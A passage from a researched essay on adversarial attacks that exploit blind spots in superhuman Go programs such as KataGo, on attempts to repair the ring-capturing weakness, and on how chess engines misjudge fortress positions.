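Wang and colleagues also tested how well attacks carry over between checkpoints, which are copies of KataGo's network saved at different stages of training. Checkpoints are much more alike than separate programs, so if attacks carry over poorly even between them, a low win rate against Leela Zero is weak evidence that it lacks KataGo's weaknesses.

One adversary trained against KataGo's strongest network, and another trained against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Each did better against the network it had trained on, however much that network searched. The first adversary had more trouble with the earlier checkpoint, even though that checkpoint is weaker at Go.

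The pass adversary became more specialised as it trained. For much of its training, it won more than 90% of its games against both networks. By the end, it beat the strongest network almost every time but won only about 22% of its games against the older one.

A later experiment separates the effect of the network from that of the training games. After the KataGo project added ring positions to its training, researchers trained the cyclic adversary further, until it won 47% of its games against one of the updated networks at 4,096 visits. Against another updated network, which had a different size and layout but was trained on the same self-play games, it won only 12.75%. Its win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97.3% before the extra training to 56% afterward.

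The win rate can drop by almost three quarters between two networks that learned from the same games, so a larger drop between KataGo and a program with its own code, games and search settings is hardly surprising.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the checkpoint results that different checkpoints have their own vulnerabilities. That may be partly right, but a checkpoint can also resist an attack without judging the position any better. When the cyclic adversary began to capture large groups that were short of liberties, its win rate against one very early checkpoint fell. After looking at sample games, the team's Go expert suspected that this checkpoint had not detected the danger, but played many defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and that some happened to save the group.

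This is one expert's interpretation of a small sample. If it is correct, the early checkpoint did better than a much stronger network even though it was no better at detecting the threat.

Attacks do sometimes carry over well. For nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo to resist an adversary and training the adversary to beat the new version. The later adversaries could generally also beat the earlier versions of KataGo.

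A successful transfer is much more informative than a failed one. If a novice-level attacker wins even a few games against a superhuman program, the program almost certainly has a serious weakness. If the attacker loses every game, the program may evaluate the critical positions correctly, or it may never have reached them. A better test of whether a second program shares the first one's blind spot is to give it those positions directly or train a new adversary against it.

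### An attack on a copy of AlphaZero

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) also found that a trained attacker could beat a Go program, in this case one other than KataGo. Their paper, *Approximate Exploitability*, aimed to measure how badly an agent can do against an opponent that knows its weaknesses. Measuring this exactly requires finding the best possible counter-strategy, which is infeasible in Go, so they trained a program to approximate it. Their method closely resembles the one Wang and colleagues used against KataGo.

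The victim was a private copy of AlphaZero, trained with the original code for the full number of steps. The attacker won 90% of its games when the copy didn't search and 65% when the copy searched with 800 visits per move.

The copy's strength at 800 visits is uncertain. Wang and colleagues compared the copy with human players indirectly, through several other programs, and got very different estimates. One was a rating of 3,174, about the level of the world's 300th-best player. Another was 3,813, just below the top human at the time, and a third put the copy slightly above Lee Sedol. The researchers conclude that it played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman.

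We don't know whether the attacker exploited rings. Wang and colleagues compare the two projects' methods and win rates, but they don't say that the attackers used the same strategy. The program is private, so outsiders can't test it on ring positions. A high win rate doesn't show that the attacker used rings, because much the same training method produced two unrelated attacks on KataGo.

So the result is good evidence that strong self-play programs other than KataGo can be exploited, but it shouldn't be counted as another case of the ring weakness.

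### Ladders and liberty counts

Go programs share other weaknesses, some of which people knew about before the adversary existed. Wang and colleagues list several, largely from conversations with KataGo's creator.

The simplest is the ladder, often the first tactic a beginner learns. One player threatens to capture a stone, and the other can escape only by extending it. The attacker then has only one way to renew the threat. The chase moves diagonally across the board until the escaping stones either hit the edge, where the attacker captures them, or connect to a friendly stone already in their path. If they connect, the attacker is usually left in a terrible position.

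A person can work out a ladder by following the diagonal with a finger. The players have almost no choices, but the chase can last dozens of moves, and the result depends on stones on the far side of the board. A program whose network misjudges the outcome has to search to the end of the chase to correct the error.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) mentions that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders. According to Wang and colleagues, many programs have this problem. It is worst early in training and when programs search little, but it still occurs with thousands of visits per move. KataGo avoids it because handwritten code works out the ladders and includes the result in the network's input.

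Programs also sometimes fail to detect that a very large group is about to run out of liberties. The known cases involve slightly unusual positions that an intermediate human player would still judge correctly. KataGo again uses handwritten code, here to count the liberties and pass the numbers to the network.

That help reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. This mistake let the cyclic adversary win many of its early games against KataGo playing without search.

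### The flying dagger opening

Unlike the first two weaknesses, the third involves positions that people also find difficult. The flying dagger, named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, is an extremely complicated sequence of opening moves in one corner of the board. In some variations, a player has to find a strange-looking move to avoid falling behind.

KataGo's developer dealt with this by adding a large collection of flying dagger variations to the training. According to *Experimental Neural Nets*, the release notes for some of the resulting networks, KataGo still produced all the training games by playing itself, but some games started from positions from human games or other outside sources. For a few of these positions, the developer also supplied a good move that the network might overlook, and the program had to search that move more deeply.

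A small natural experiment tests what happens without these corrections. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, entirely on games against itself. They mainly wanted to find the cause of the ring weakness, but they also arranged three games against professionals, which the project's *Vision transformer* page analyses.

The program beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional. It then lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, who started the flying dagger sequence at move 8. The program made slight inaccuracies, then larger mistakes at moves 34, 36 and 38, and never caught up. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in the rematch. At move 11 the program played a move that allowed the sequence, but Li chose a simpler continuation, and the program won by four points.

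One loss could be chance, and the judgement that those moves were mistakes comes from KataGo. Still, the program had a new type of network and was trained on none of KataGo's games, yet it misplayed the same opening that earlier programs had misplayed. This suggests that self-play tends to reproduce the weakness unless someone corrects it.

KataGo handles ladders, liberty counts and the flying dagger better than many other programs because its developer knew about these problems and worked on each one separately. In such positions it could be a useful check on, say, ELF OpenGo. No developer had worked on rings before the adversary exposed the problem, and every program tested got them wrong. If this is typical, a comparison based on well-known weaknesses will make Go programs look more independent than they are, because some developers have already fixed those weaknesses.

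## Attempts to repair the cyclic weakness, and what they show about its cause

Every Go program tested misjudges rings, even though separate teams built them and trained them mostly on different games. The programs share three features that could explain this: convolutional networks, learning by playing against themselves, and deep learning, which means training many-layered networks on examples.

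Since late 2022, people have tried to repair the weakness by changing the positions a program trains on, the opponents it faces or the type of network it uses. No repair has fully worked, but each one changes something that might cause the weakness, so the results help narrow down the cause.

### Three possible causes

In a convolutional network, each layer calculates new values for a board point from the previous layer's values at that point and its neighbours, so information moves across the board one small step per layer. Tseng and colleagues report that David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is alive, and that this rule fails on larger groups. On a ring, for example, it might count the same liberties more than once.

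As a simplified example, suppose each stone passes a running count of liberties to the next stone in both directions, one step per layer. In a straight row, the counts stop at the ends, and every stone arrives at the right total. A ring has no ends, so the counts keep going round. If the ring has 20 stones and five liberties, each stone's total is about ten after 20 layers, when the counts have gone all the way round in both directions, and about 20 after 40 layers. A group in serious danger then looks safe. KataGo's hand-coded liberty count wouldn't correct this in time, because it only marks groups with three liberties or fewer.

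KataGo's network isn't purely local, which is a difficulty for this idea. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says one of the first things he tried was letting a single layer combine information from the whole board. This made KataGo much stronger, but it still misjudged rings.

Wu's broader explanation in the interview is that networks learn rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but can fail for unusual ones. For example, an eye is usually false, meaning that it won't keep a group alive, if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a ring-shaped group that players call a two-headed dragon, two eyes look false by this rule but keep the group alive anyway. This rule can't be the whole problem, because it would make KataGo too pessimistic about rings, and KataGo was too optimistic against the adversary.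 But Wu may still be right that rings are so rare in the training games that the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and gets them wrong.

Self-play could cause that rarity. Tseng and colleagues think that a program may explore less when its opponent always shares its misjudgements, and so settle into misjudging groups in a way that neither side ever exploits.

The weakness may also come from deep learning in general. People usually understand rings after a few examples, while a network seems to need many examples of every variation. If so, networks would misjudge rings regardless of their architecture or opponents.

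Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on, for cyclic and non-cyclic groups. Such a comparison can help show how the network judges a group. It can't by itself identify the cause of the weakness, because any of the proposed causes could lead a network to treat rings differently.

### Adding ring positions to KataGo's training

In December 2022, the KataGo project began using hand-written ring positions to start 0.08% of its self-play games. As online players found other kinds of ring that fooled KataGo, the project added those too, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo still played both sides of these games, but rings now appeared regularly in its training. If the weakness was mainly due to the rarity of rings, this should have helped a lot.

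KataGo's new training did stop the original adversary, which no longer won any games against the network of December 2023. Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker against the repaired program, starting from one that had won 47% of its games against a network from May 2023. After more training, the attacker won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, and the researchers suspect that KataGo's new training had left the attacker fewer kinds of ring to exploit.

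In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary to KataGo's training. By May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. So Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary from the same starting point. This one needed the equivalent of 293 more days on a V100 chip, compared with 1,098 for the previous one. It won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 1,024 visits. It was still improving when the researchers stopped because of the cost.

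The new adversary's rings are larger and more oblong. It also beats the older networks, and against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits it wins 35% of games, compared with the previous adversary's 27%. So this weakness existed before KataGo's extra training, and the previous adversary had found a different one.

This pattern suggests that KataGo learned to handle the rings in its training and very similar ones, without learning what makes rings different. A beginner who has lost one ring, by contrast, can apply the lesson to an oblong one. In the interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved. He points to the number of possible combinations, since groups can have different numbers of liberties and different kinds of eyes, and three or four groups may be fighting at once. Hand-made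 examples can cover only some of these combinations.

Still, a few tenths of a percent is a small share. The network might have learned the general idea if it had seen more rings, or more varied ones.

### A weakness without a ring

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that doesn't involve a ring. To encourage a different strategy, they started training from an early version of the original adversary that hadn't yet learned to capture rings. The new adversary won 91% of its games against the network playing at 512 visits, eight times as much search as the network needs to be superhuman. Training the adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

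The attack depends on superko, a rule against recreating an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo plays a stone next to one of its own, where the adversary can capture both. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the move is illegal because it would recreate an earlier position. Meanwhile, one of the adversary's dead groups has come back to life. Tseng and colleagues call this the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones. A person could avoid it by not adding the second stone.

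The mistake is odd because KataGo trained with superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. Even without the rule, the gift wouldn't benefit KataGo.

Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged these positions too. After he added such positions to the training, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Extra search also helps more against this attack than against the ring attacks, presumably because the mistake shows up within a few moves.

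No theory about counting liberties around a loop can explain the gift attack. Both it and the cyclic attack could work because the network learns something that is true in nearly all its games and then applies it to the rare exceptions. Superko rarely changes which move is best, and whether a group forms a ring rarely decides whether it lives. This is some evidence that the cause is rarity and poor generalisation, though Tseng and colleagues report the gift attack only against KataGo, and we don't know whether other programs would make the same mistake.

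### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second repair, Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of alternating training, exposed KataGo to far more rings. It began with the 2022 network and the original adversary. In each defence phase, the network played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Because it learned only from its own moves, each game against the adversary produced half as much data as a game of self-play, so about a tenth of the data came from adversary games.

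This also changed the opponent. In KataGo's official training on ring positions, the network still played against itself, while here it played an opponent that did little except exploit its mistakes.

At 256 visits, each repaired network soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it trained with. But it rarely reached 100%, even though amateurs can beat that adversary's strategy. The next adversary then learned a variation that worked. After the ninth round, the last adversary won 59% of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training all the adversaries took 26% as much computation as training the final network.

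All nine adversaries captured rings. They differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones they placed inside it. A person would find these differences subtle and the attack no harder to stop.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether the final network was vulnerable mainly to the line of adversaries that had adapted to it round by round. They trained a new adversary, again starting from the early version that didn't capture rings, without access to the networks from the earlier rounds. It still learned to capture rings, and with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final network, it won 81% of its games at 512 visits.

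At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4%, and further training didn't help. *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page on this experiment, describes the network as easy to attack until it searches a lot. A second fresh adversary likewise failed against deeper search, though it won 91% of its games at 512 visits. The original adversary, in contrast, had quickly progressed from beating KataGo when it searched little to beating it when it searched a lot. So the nine rounds made the program harder to exploit, mainly because search could now correct more of its mistakes.

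The repaired network was weaker in ordinary play. The unrepaired 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final one when both used 4,096 visits. Some of that loss in strength may have occurred because Tseng and colleagues switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to keep the code simple.

These results weaken the simplest version of the self-play explanation, that KataGo misjudges rings only because its opponent never exploits the mistake. For nine rounds the opponent did exploit it, and the network still failed on slightly different rings. But each adversary relied on one kind of ring, so the network trained against only a few kinds. It had also learned its faulty way of judging groups long before the repair began. A program trained against many kinds of ring from the start might learn a better way to judge groups.

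### Replacing the convolutions

Tseng and colleagues' third repair tests the convolution hypothesis most directly. It replaces KataGo's convolutional network with the vision transformer that misplayed the flying dagger. A single layer of this network can combine information from any two points on the board, so it can process a ring that stretches across half the board as easily as a few adjacent stones.

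The program was trained by a method similar to KataGo's but only on its own games, so it can't have copied KataGo's misjudgements. Training took the equivalent of 563 days on a V100 chip. Tseng and colleagues estimate that, at 32,768 visits, the program plays as well as the best human professionals.

The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. This is a little less surprising than its similar win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, because the transformer is weaker than a top professional at that setting. But the adversary is such a weak player that 2.5% is still surprisingly high.

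After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine beat the program at the same setting without computer help. He says on the *Vision transformer* page that he kept plenty of liberties in his surrounding groups, so the program had to recognise the danger early to save its ring, and it failed to do so. The transformer also misjudges rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, so the length of a ring on a full-sized board can't be the only difficulty.

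The table compares the three repairs. The last column gives the adversary's total training computation as a percentage of the attacked program's.

| Program attacked | Program's visits | Games won by the adversary | Adversary's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
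| KataGo after nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The attack in the last row looks computationally heavy because most of its total comes from the adversary's earlier training against KataGo, and because the transformer itself took little computation to train. The extra training against the transformer took less computation than the transformer's own training.

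Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution doesn't cause the weakness, although they allow that a much deeper transformer or some other architecture might avoid it. Their experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolutions, but the weakness could have more than one cause, and the experiment doesn't rule out that convolutions make it worse.

The experiment is evidence against the claim that programs misjudge rings because their networks can't take in the whole board at once, but it doesn't refute the idea that networks learn a local rule. A transformer can use the whole board but doesn't have to. In ordinary games a rule based on neighbouring stones works nearly all the time, and a transformer could learn the same rule as a convolutional network.

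The result also matters to anyone looking for a second opinion on a position. A program with a different type of network that trained entirely on its own games has the same blind spot as KataGo, even though it would seem to be a fairly independent checker.

### A hybrid network that learned from people

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) at Academia Sinica in Taiwan got a more encouraging result with ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional layers with transformer layers. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, they compare it with a purely convolutional network with the same number of blocks.

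The test started new games from positions in 24 earlier games where the original adversary had built a ring against KataGo. Each network played the adversary 30 times from each position, for 720 games per network. The adversary succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet. ResTNet was also better at predicting whether stones in a ladder would escape. It was right in 80% of cases, compared with 59% for the convolutional network.

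The ring was already on the board, so a failure to set up the trap alone can't explain why the adversary won only 24% of its games against ResTNet. But the adversary hadn't trained against ResTNet. KataGo's repaired networks also did well against old adversaries and then lost most of their games to new ones, so an adversary trained against ResTNet would probably win more than 24%.

Ju and colleagues also measured how well each network predicted who would own the stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 (White) to +1 (Black). The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. A network that always answered 0, favoring neither player, would score about 1. So the convolutional network was confidently wrong about most rings, and ResTNet did no better on average than always answering 0. ResTNet may have been right about some rings and badly wrong about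 others.

This experiment may be more informative about self-play than about transformers. To save computation, Ju and colleagues trained both networks on a million games between strong human players instead of by self-play. The convolutional network still misjudged rings, so a program can have this weakness without learning from games against itself.

This doesn't rule out self-play as a cause. Large rings are rare in human games too, so both ways of training provide few examples, and self-play could still be the reason programs like KataGo never get more. The networks trained on human games were also much smaller than KataGo's main ones, and they may misjudge rings partly because they are weaker in general. But deep learning is the only one of the three possible causes present in every program that has failed.

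### KataGo in 2026

The networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked are now old. In May 2024 the KataGo project began releasing larger and stronger networks, but the researchers didn't test them because doing so would have meant adapting their software. According to KataGo's training site, the strongest network with a reliable rating in July 2026 was ZhiziGo's large one from April.

KataGo has since changed its architecture as well. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training transformers. That summer, the online analysis service AI Sensei announced in *Transformers are here* that it had switched to KataGo's strongest transformer network. AI Sensei reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreads in complicated fights, but gives no results for rings.

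The new network may well handle rings better than its predecessors, but fewer mistakes in ordinary fights are weak evidence of that. The networks of 2023 and 2024 were also stronger than the one before them, and adversaries still beat them. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built shows that changing the architecture alone isn't enough to remove the weakness. The only good test would be to train a new adversary against the new network.

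In August 2026, the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网) quoted Ke Jie, who has won eight world titles, as saying on a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs. He said that if a person plays like an idiot, making chaotic moves, the program follows along and eventually loses, even with a nine-stone handicap in its favour. He also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about this. His account closely matches Pelrine's games from years earlier, including the nine stones, and he didn't name a program version or present any new games, so it is hardly evidence about KataGo's current networks.

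KataGo also has an experimental feature for analysis, from October 2025 and off by default, that saves what the search finds deeper in a line. If a user plays through a position until KataGo finds a move it had missed, and then steps back, the search is far more likely to find that move in the earlier position. This could help with a ring, but only if the user already suspects that something is wrong.

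### Training methods that could separate the remaining causes

After the transformer experiment, the main possible causes are self-play and deep learning in general. The experiment can't separate them because the transformer uses both. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network makes self-play a less likely cause, but rings are rare in human games too, as they are in self-play. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to keep the network the same and change how its opponents are chosen.

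Tseng and colleagues name several methods that nobody has yet tried as a repair for this weakness. One is to train a population of players with different strategies, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft. A related method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a pool of players and repeatedly adds a new one trained to beat a mixture of those already in it. A player that discovered how to exploit rings would stay in the pool, and later players would have to cope with it. Researchers have already trained teams of varied agents in chess, though for a different kind of position.

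DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, still uses self-play but changes the learning rule. The new rule is designed to find a strategy that no opponent can exploit, not just one that beats the program's current version.

One test would be to train KataGo's network with one of these methods, without giving it any ring positions by hand, and then train a new adversary against it. If the adversary failed even with plenty of computation, that would be strong evidence that ordinary self-play caused the weakness and that the network could have learned about rings from the right opponents.

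If the adversary succeeded, the result would be harder to interpret, because the network might be bad at learning about rings or the population might never have discovered them. The researchers would have to count how many rings, and how many kinds, came up in training. If the network had trained on thousands of varied rings from the start and still failed on a new kind, self-play would seem a much less important cause, and the way networks generalise a more likely one.

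A simpler experiment could test generalisation directly. Researchers could use a program to generate ring positions that vary in size, shape, number of liberties and the stones inside, train a network on all but one kind, and test whether it judges the missing kind correctly. This would work best with a network that starts from random settings, unlike the one in the nine-round repair, so that it has no faulty rule to unlearn.

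The main obstacle to using populations is the amount of computation they need. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, and a varied population would need many more attackers. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to find attacks with less computation. They found that KataGo can learn to resist any fixed attack with fairly little training, so a large enough collection of attacks might cover the rings that matter, even if the network never learns to handle rings in general.

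## Fortress positions in chess

Both Stockfish and AlphaZero-style engines score many fortresses as wins for the side with more material, although that side can't break in. Chess players have known about this weakness for years and compose positions to demonstrate it, whereas few people knew that Go programs misjudge rings of stones until an adversary exploited the error.

### Why the extra material misleads an engine

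*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) includes a very simple example. White has a king, a bishop and pawns on e4, f5 and g6. Black has only a king and pawns on e5, f6 and g7. (The letters are columns, and the numbers are rows counted from White's side.) Each pawn is stuck behind an enemy pawn. All the black pawns stand on dark squares, and White's bishop can reach only light ones. The pawn on g7 protects f6, and the pawn on f6 protects e5. Black moves the king back and forth, keeping it close enough to protect g7, and White can do nothing about it.

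Engines give their scores in units of roughly a pawn, and a bishop is worth about three, so an engine that relies on material will put White well ahead for having an extra bishop. Searching deeper doesn't correct this, because White still has the bishop at the end of every line. A person would notice that nothing is changing, but the engine only compares the scores, which all favour White.

In most winning positions, the score climbs as the engine searches deeper and finds ways to win more material or give checkmate. Guid and Bratko (2012), in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, suggested detecting fortresses by looking for a score that stays high without rising. They tested 12 fortresses from an endgame manual with Rybka and Houdini, two of the top engines of the time, searching to a depth of 20 half-moves (moves by one player). In all 12, the scores hardly changed beyond a certain depth.

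A flat score is only a warning sign of a fortress, though. In another position from the manual, Rybka's score was just as flat, but White can break through by sacrificing two pawns. With its normal settings, Rybka didn't recommend the first sacrifice even at a depth of 30. An older version of Rybka also gave the same score to every winning position with a king and rook against a lone king. When it searched ten half-moves ahead, it failed to win 19 of 100 such games.

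### The fifty-move rule and tablebases

Under the fifty-move rule, a game is a draw once each side has made 50 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. Engines score a line as a draw if their search reaches that point. But when a fortress has just formed, the draw may be 100 half-moves away. In one 2025 test of a fortress, Stockfish 17.1 searched to a depth of 60, examining almost nine billion positions, and still scored the position as a two-pawn advantage for White.

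As the fifty-move count rises during a game, the engine's search can reach the draw, and the score drops. The side with more material can restart the count with a capture or a pawn move, but often only by giving something up. Copeland writes in *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* that Rybka's bad move against Nakamura in 2008 was a pawn sacrifice to avoid a draw by this rule.

A tablebase gives the exact result, so an engine that can look up a fortress in one will score it correctly. But most fortresses have too many pieces. The simple example above has nine, counting pawns and kings. In the forum thread *Funny fortress position*, a programmer dismissed tablebases as a solution for a 12-piece position because complete ones didn't yet cover even eight pieces. In many other endgames, the players exchange pieces until the search reaches positions that the tablebase covers, but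 this may never happen in a fortress because the defender often avoids exchanges or has none to make.

### Defending a fortress and attacking one

An engine can hold a fortress that it wrongly scores as lost, as long as it scores the right move above the others, for example at −7 when every other move is at −12. A 2017 chess column in Business Standard describes a famous blocked position that every engine scored as lost for the defender, although an engine playing that side would find the right moves and draw.

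The error does more harm to the side with more material, which may turn a winning position into a drawn fortress. In a 1970 game between Arshak Petrosian and Laszlo Hazai, Hazai was losing and offered his queen for a knight. Petrosian took it, and Hazai then closed the position so that Petrosian's queen could not get in. Petrosian could have won by declining the queen and going after a pawn. Guid and Bratko report that all the leading engines of 2012 would also have taken the queen. In the final fortress, Rybka's score stayed between 6.74 and 6.80 pawns at every depth from 2 to 20.

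So an analyst has more reason to worry about some misjudged fortresses than others. A defensive move may well be right even if the engine wrongly evaluates the position as lost, but if the engine recommends winning a queen and the score then stops rising, taking the queen may be a mistake.

### The Penrose position

The best-known composed fortress is by the mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Black's king, queen and rooks are stuck behind locked pawns on one side of the board. Only the bishops can move, and all three are confined to dark squares. White draws by moving the king from one light square to another, where the bishops can never attack it. White could capture a rook with a pawn, but that would free Black's other pieces and lose the game.

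Zahavy and colleagues made small changes to the position and checked the results with a web version of Stockfish, which is weaker than the full program. Stockfish correctly evaluated the position as a draw when Black had only one bishop, but as a win for Black when there were two. It was correct again when they replaced the second bishop with three extra pawns, but wrong when they added a fourth. None of this material helps Black, so every version was a draw. Stockfish seems to recognise such a draw only while Black's material advantage is below some limit.

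AlphaZero also misjudged the original position, but in a different way and perhaps for a different reason. A version with shortened training predicted without search that White would win, although White has far less material. After a search, it predicted that White would lose. Its network had probably never trained on anything similar.

### AlphaZero on two sets of puzzles

Zahavy and colleagues put together two sets of positions to test AlphaZero. The Penrose set consists of 53 positions: two by Penrose and variations on them, blocked positions that the team composed, and several fortresses from earlier collections. AlphaZero has to predict the result as a number, with 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a win. It solves a position if its estimate after a search is within 0.25 of the correct value. The challenge set has 15 puzzles, most of which require a sequence of correct moves. The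 aim is to build a fortress in some puzzles and to find a long or unusual win in others.

In a first experiment, a version of AlphaZero with a shortened training run searched a million positions per puzzle and solved 3.64% of the Penrose set and 11.76% of the challenge set. The researchers then trained another version that started half of its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. This version solved 96.23% of the Penrose set and 76.47% of the challenge set.

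Penrose has argued that a computer can't fully reproduce human thought because thought isn't entirely computation. This result is evidence that solving his chess positions, at least, takes only ordinary trial and error. AlphaZero was bad at them because it hadn't practised them.

The researchers also tested whether the training carried over to new positions. They trained AlphaZero on 36 randomly chosen positions from the Penrose set and tested it on the other 17. It solved 15 of them (88.24%). In a second test, they held out the famous Penrose position and its 16 variations and trained AlphaZero on the rest. This time it solved only 2 of the 17. As with KataGo's extra training on rings, the training helped with positions similar to those it had trained on, but much less with new kinds.

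Even the first of these two results is less impressive than it looks, because 46 of the 53 positions are draws according to the published solutions. A program that always answered "draw" would score 87%. AlphaZero could have solved 15 of the 17 random positions just by learning that strange blocked positions tend to be draws. The version that trained on all 53 positions must have learned more than this, because it solved 51.

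Three further changes helped with the remaining puzzles. The researchers added positions from the middle of the solutions, made AlphaZero try more varied moves, and started some games with the fifty-move count already as high as 80 half-moves. At 80, the draw is only 20 half-moves away, so the program can discover it much more easily. After all three changes, AlphaZero solved the whole Penrose set and 94.11% of the challenge set.

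### A team of deliberately varied players

Training on known puzzles helps only if someone already knows where the weakness is, so Zahavy and colleagues also tried to build a team whose members would generalise differently, without giving it any of the puzzles.

The team has ten players but only one network. An extra input tells the network which player it is, and this changes its suggested moves and evaluations. Player 0 tries only to win. The others also earn a reward for putting their pieces on different squares from their teammates:

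reward = λ · (game result) + (1 − λ) · (1 − (d/ℓ)³) · (φ · Δ)

Here φ describes where the pieces stand now, and Δ is the difference between this player's average piece placement and that of its most similar teammate. The dot product φ · Δ is large when the current position is typical of this player and not of the teammate. The distance between the two averages is d, and the target distance is ℓ. When d is less than ℓ, the reward pushes the two players apart. When d is greater than ℓ, the sign changes and the reward pulls them back together, so that they don't play badly just to be different. λ sets how much winning matters, and it is 1 for player 0.

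The players developed different habits, such as castling at different times and preferring different openings. This variety required no extra training games, since the whole team played only as many as a single AlphaZero.

Zahavy and colleagues also tried six ways of choosing which players faced each other, including policy-space response oracles, the method that Tseng and colleagues suggest for Go. None was clearly better on the puzzles. The researchers think this may be because chess is mostly transitive, so the result doesn't show that the method would fail against rings in Go.

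The researchers scored the team in two ways. One counts a puzzle as solved if any of the ten players solves it. This is an upper limit, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which player to believe. The other uses only the search results to pick a player. Among the players whose evaluations are close to the highest, it picks the one with the lowest, to guard against overconfidence.

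The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved after full training and a search of 100 million positions per puzzle. The conventional engines had 20 minutes per move. Crystal is a version of Stockfish with extra code for detecting fortresses. The third set, Hard Talkchess, has about 200 puzzles that computer chess enthusiasts collected because engines found them hard.

| | Penrose set | Challenge set | Hard Talkchess |
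|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 45.3 | 30.0 | 66.0 |
| Player 0 alone | 50.3 | 42.2 | 68.4 |
| Team, player picked by the rule | 49.7 | 42.2 | 77.6 |
| Team, any player correct | 54.7 | 53.3 | 84.2 |
| Stockfish 15 | 56.6 | 51.3 | 87.6 |
| Crystal 4.1 | 58.5 | 53.3 | 87.6 |

AlphaZero's 45.3% on the Penrose set is far above the 3.64% in the first experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. More search accounts for little of it, because the fully trained version already scored 40.9% when searching a million positions. The shortened training in the first experiment may account for much of the rest.

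The team helped on Hard Talkchess, where the rule solved 9 percentage points more of the positions than player 0 alone, but the rule gained nothing on the Penrose set. Even if a user could always pick the right player, the team would solve only 29 of the 53 Penrose positions, compared with 24 for AlphaZero.

All ten players therefore failed on the other 24. If each player solved half the positions and their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would fail on a given position would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The expected number of such positions in the whole set would be less than one, or one to two if each player solved only 30%. The players share most of one network, and some positions are harder than others, so strong correlation between their errors isn't surprising. But it means that the ten players, despite their different styles, count for far fewer than ten independent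 opinions.

On a set of ordinary but difficult puzzles, the varied team still solved more than repeated searches by player 0 with different random choices. This held at every team size and search length the researchers tried. Separately trained copies of AlphaZero also solved more together than one copy did, so even copies trained by the same method make somewhat different errors.

The players agreed more when they searched longer. Across 3,233 opening positions, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves with a search of 400 positions, but only 1.65 with 100,000. Some of this added agreement may be good, if longer searches lead them all to the best move. But it also means that their agreement after a long search is weaker evidence than ten independent judgments would be.

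### Better networks

Nobody seems to have repeated the team experiment with newer engines. Lc0 has instead improved through better networks, including transformers. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) argue in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that their transformer recognises fortresses that conventional engines fail to recognise.

Monroe and Chalmers give the example of a tournament game in which Lc0, using one of their earlier networks, was losing to Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. Without any search, their largest network gives the position a 76.3% chance of a draw and gives 92.8% probability to the only move that draws. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still put its own advantage at 7 pawns. Its score stayed above 3 for more than 100 moves, and Monroe and Chalmers say a score of 3 corresponds to a winning chance of more than 99%.

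The researchers chose this single game to illustrate a strength of their own network. It shows that a network can recognise a fortress almost at once, but not how reliably it does so.

### Leela's queen sacrifice in April 2025

Another fortress arose in a match between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) on 8 April 2025. *Man and machine* (The Spectator, 2025) explains the main idea, and *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0* (Uski) gives all the moves.

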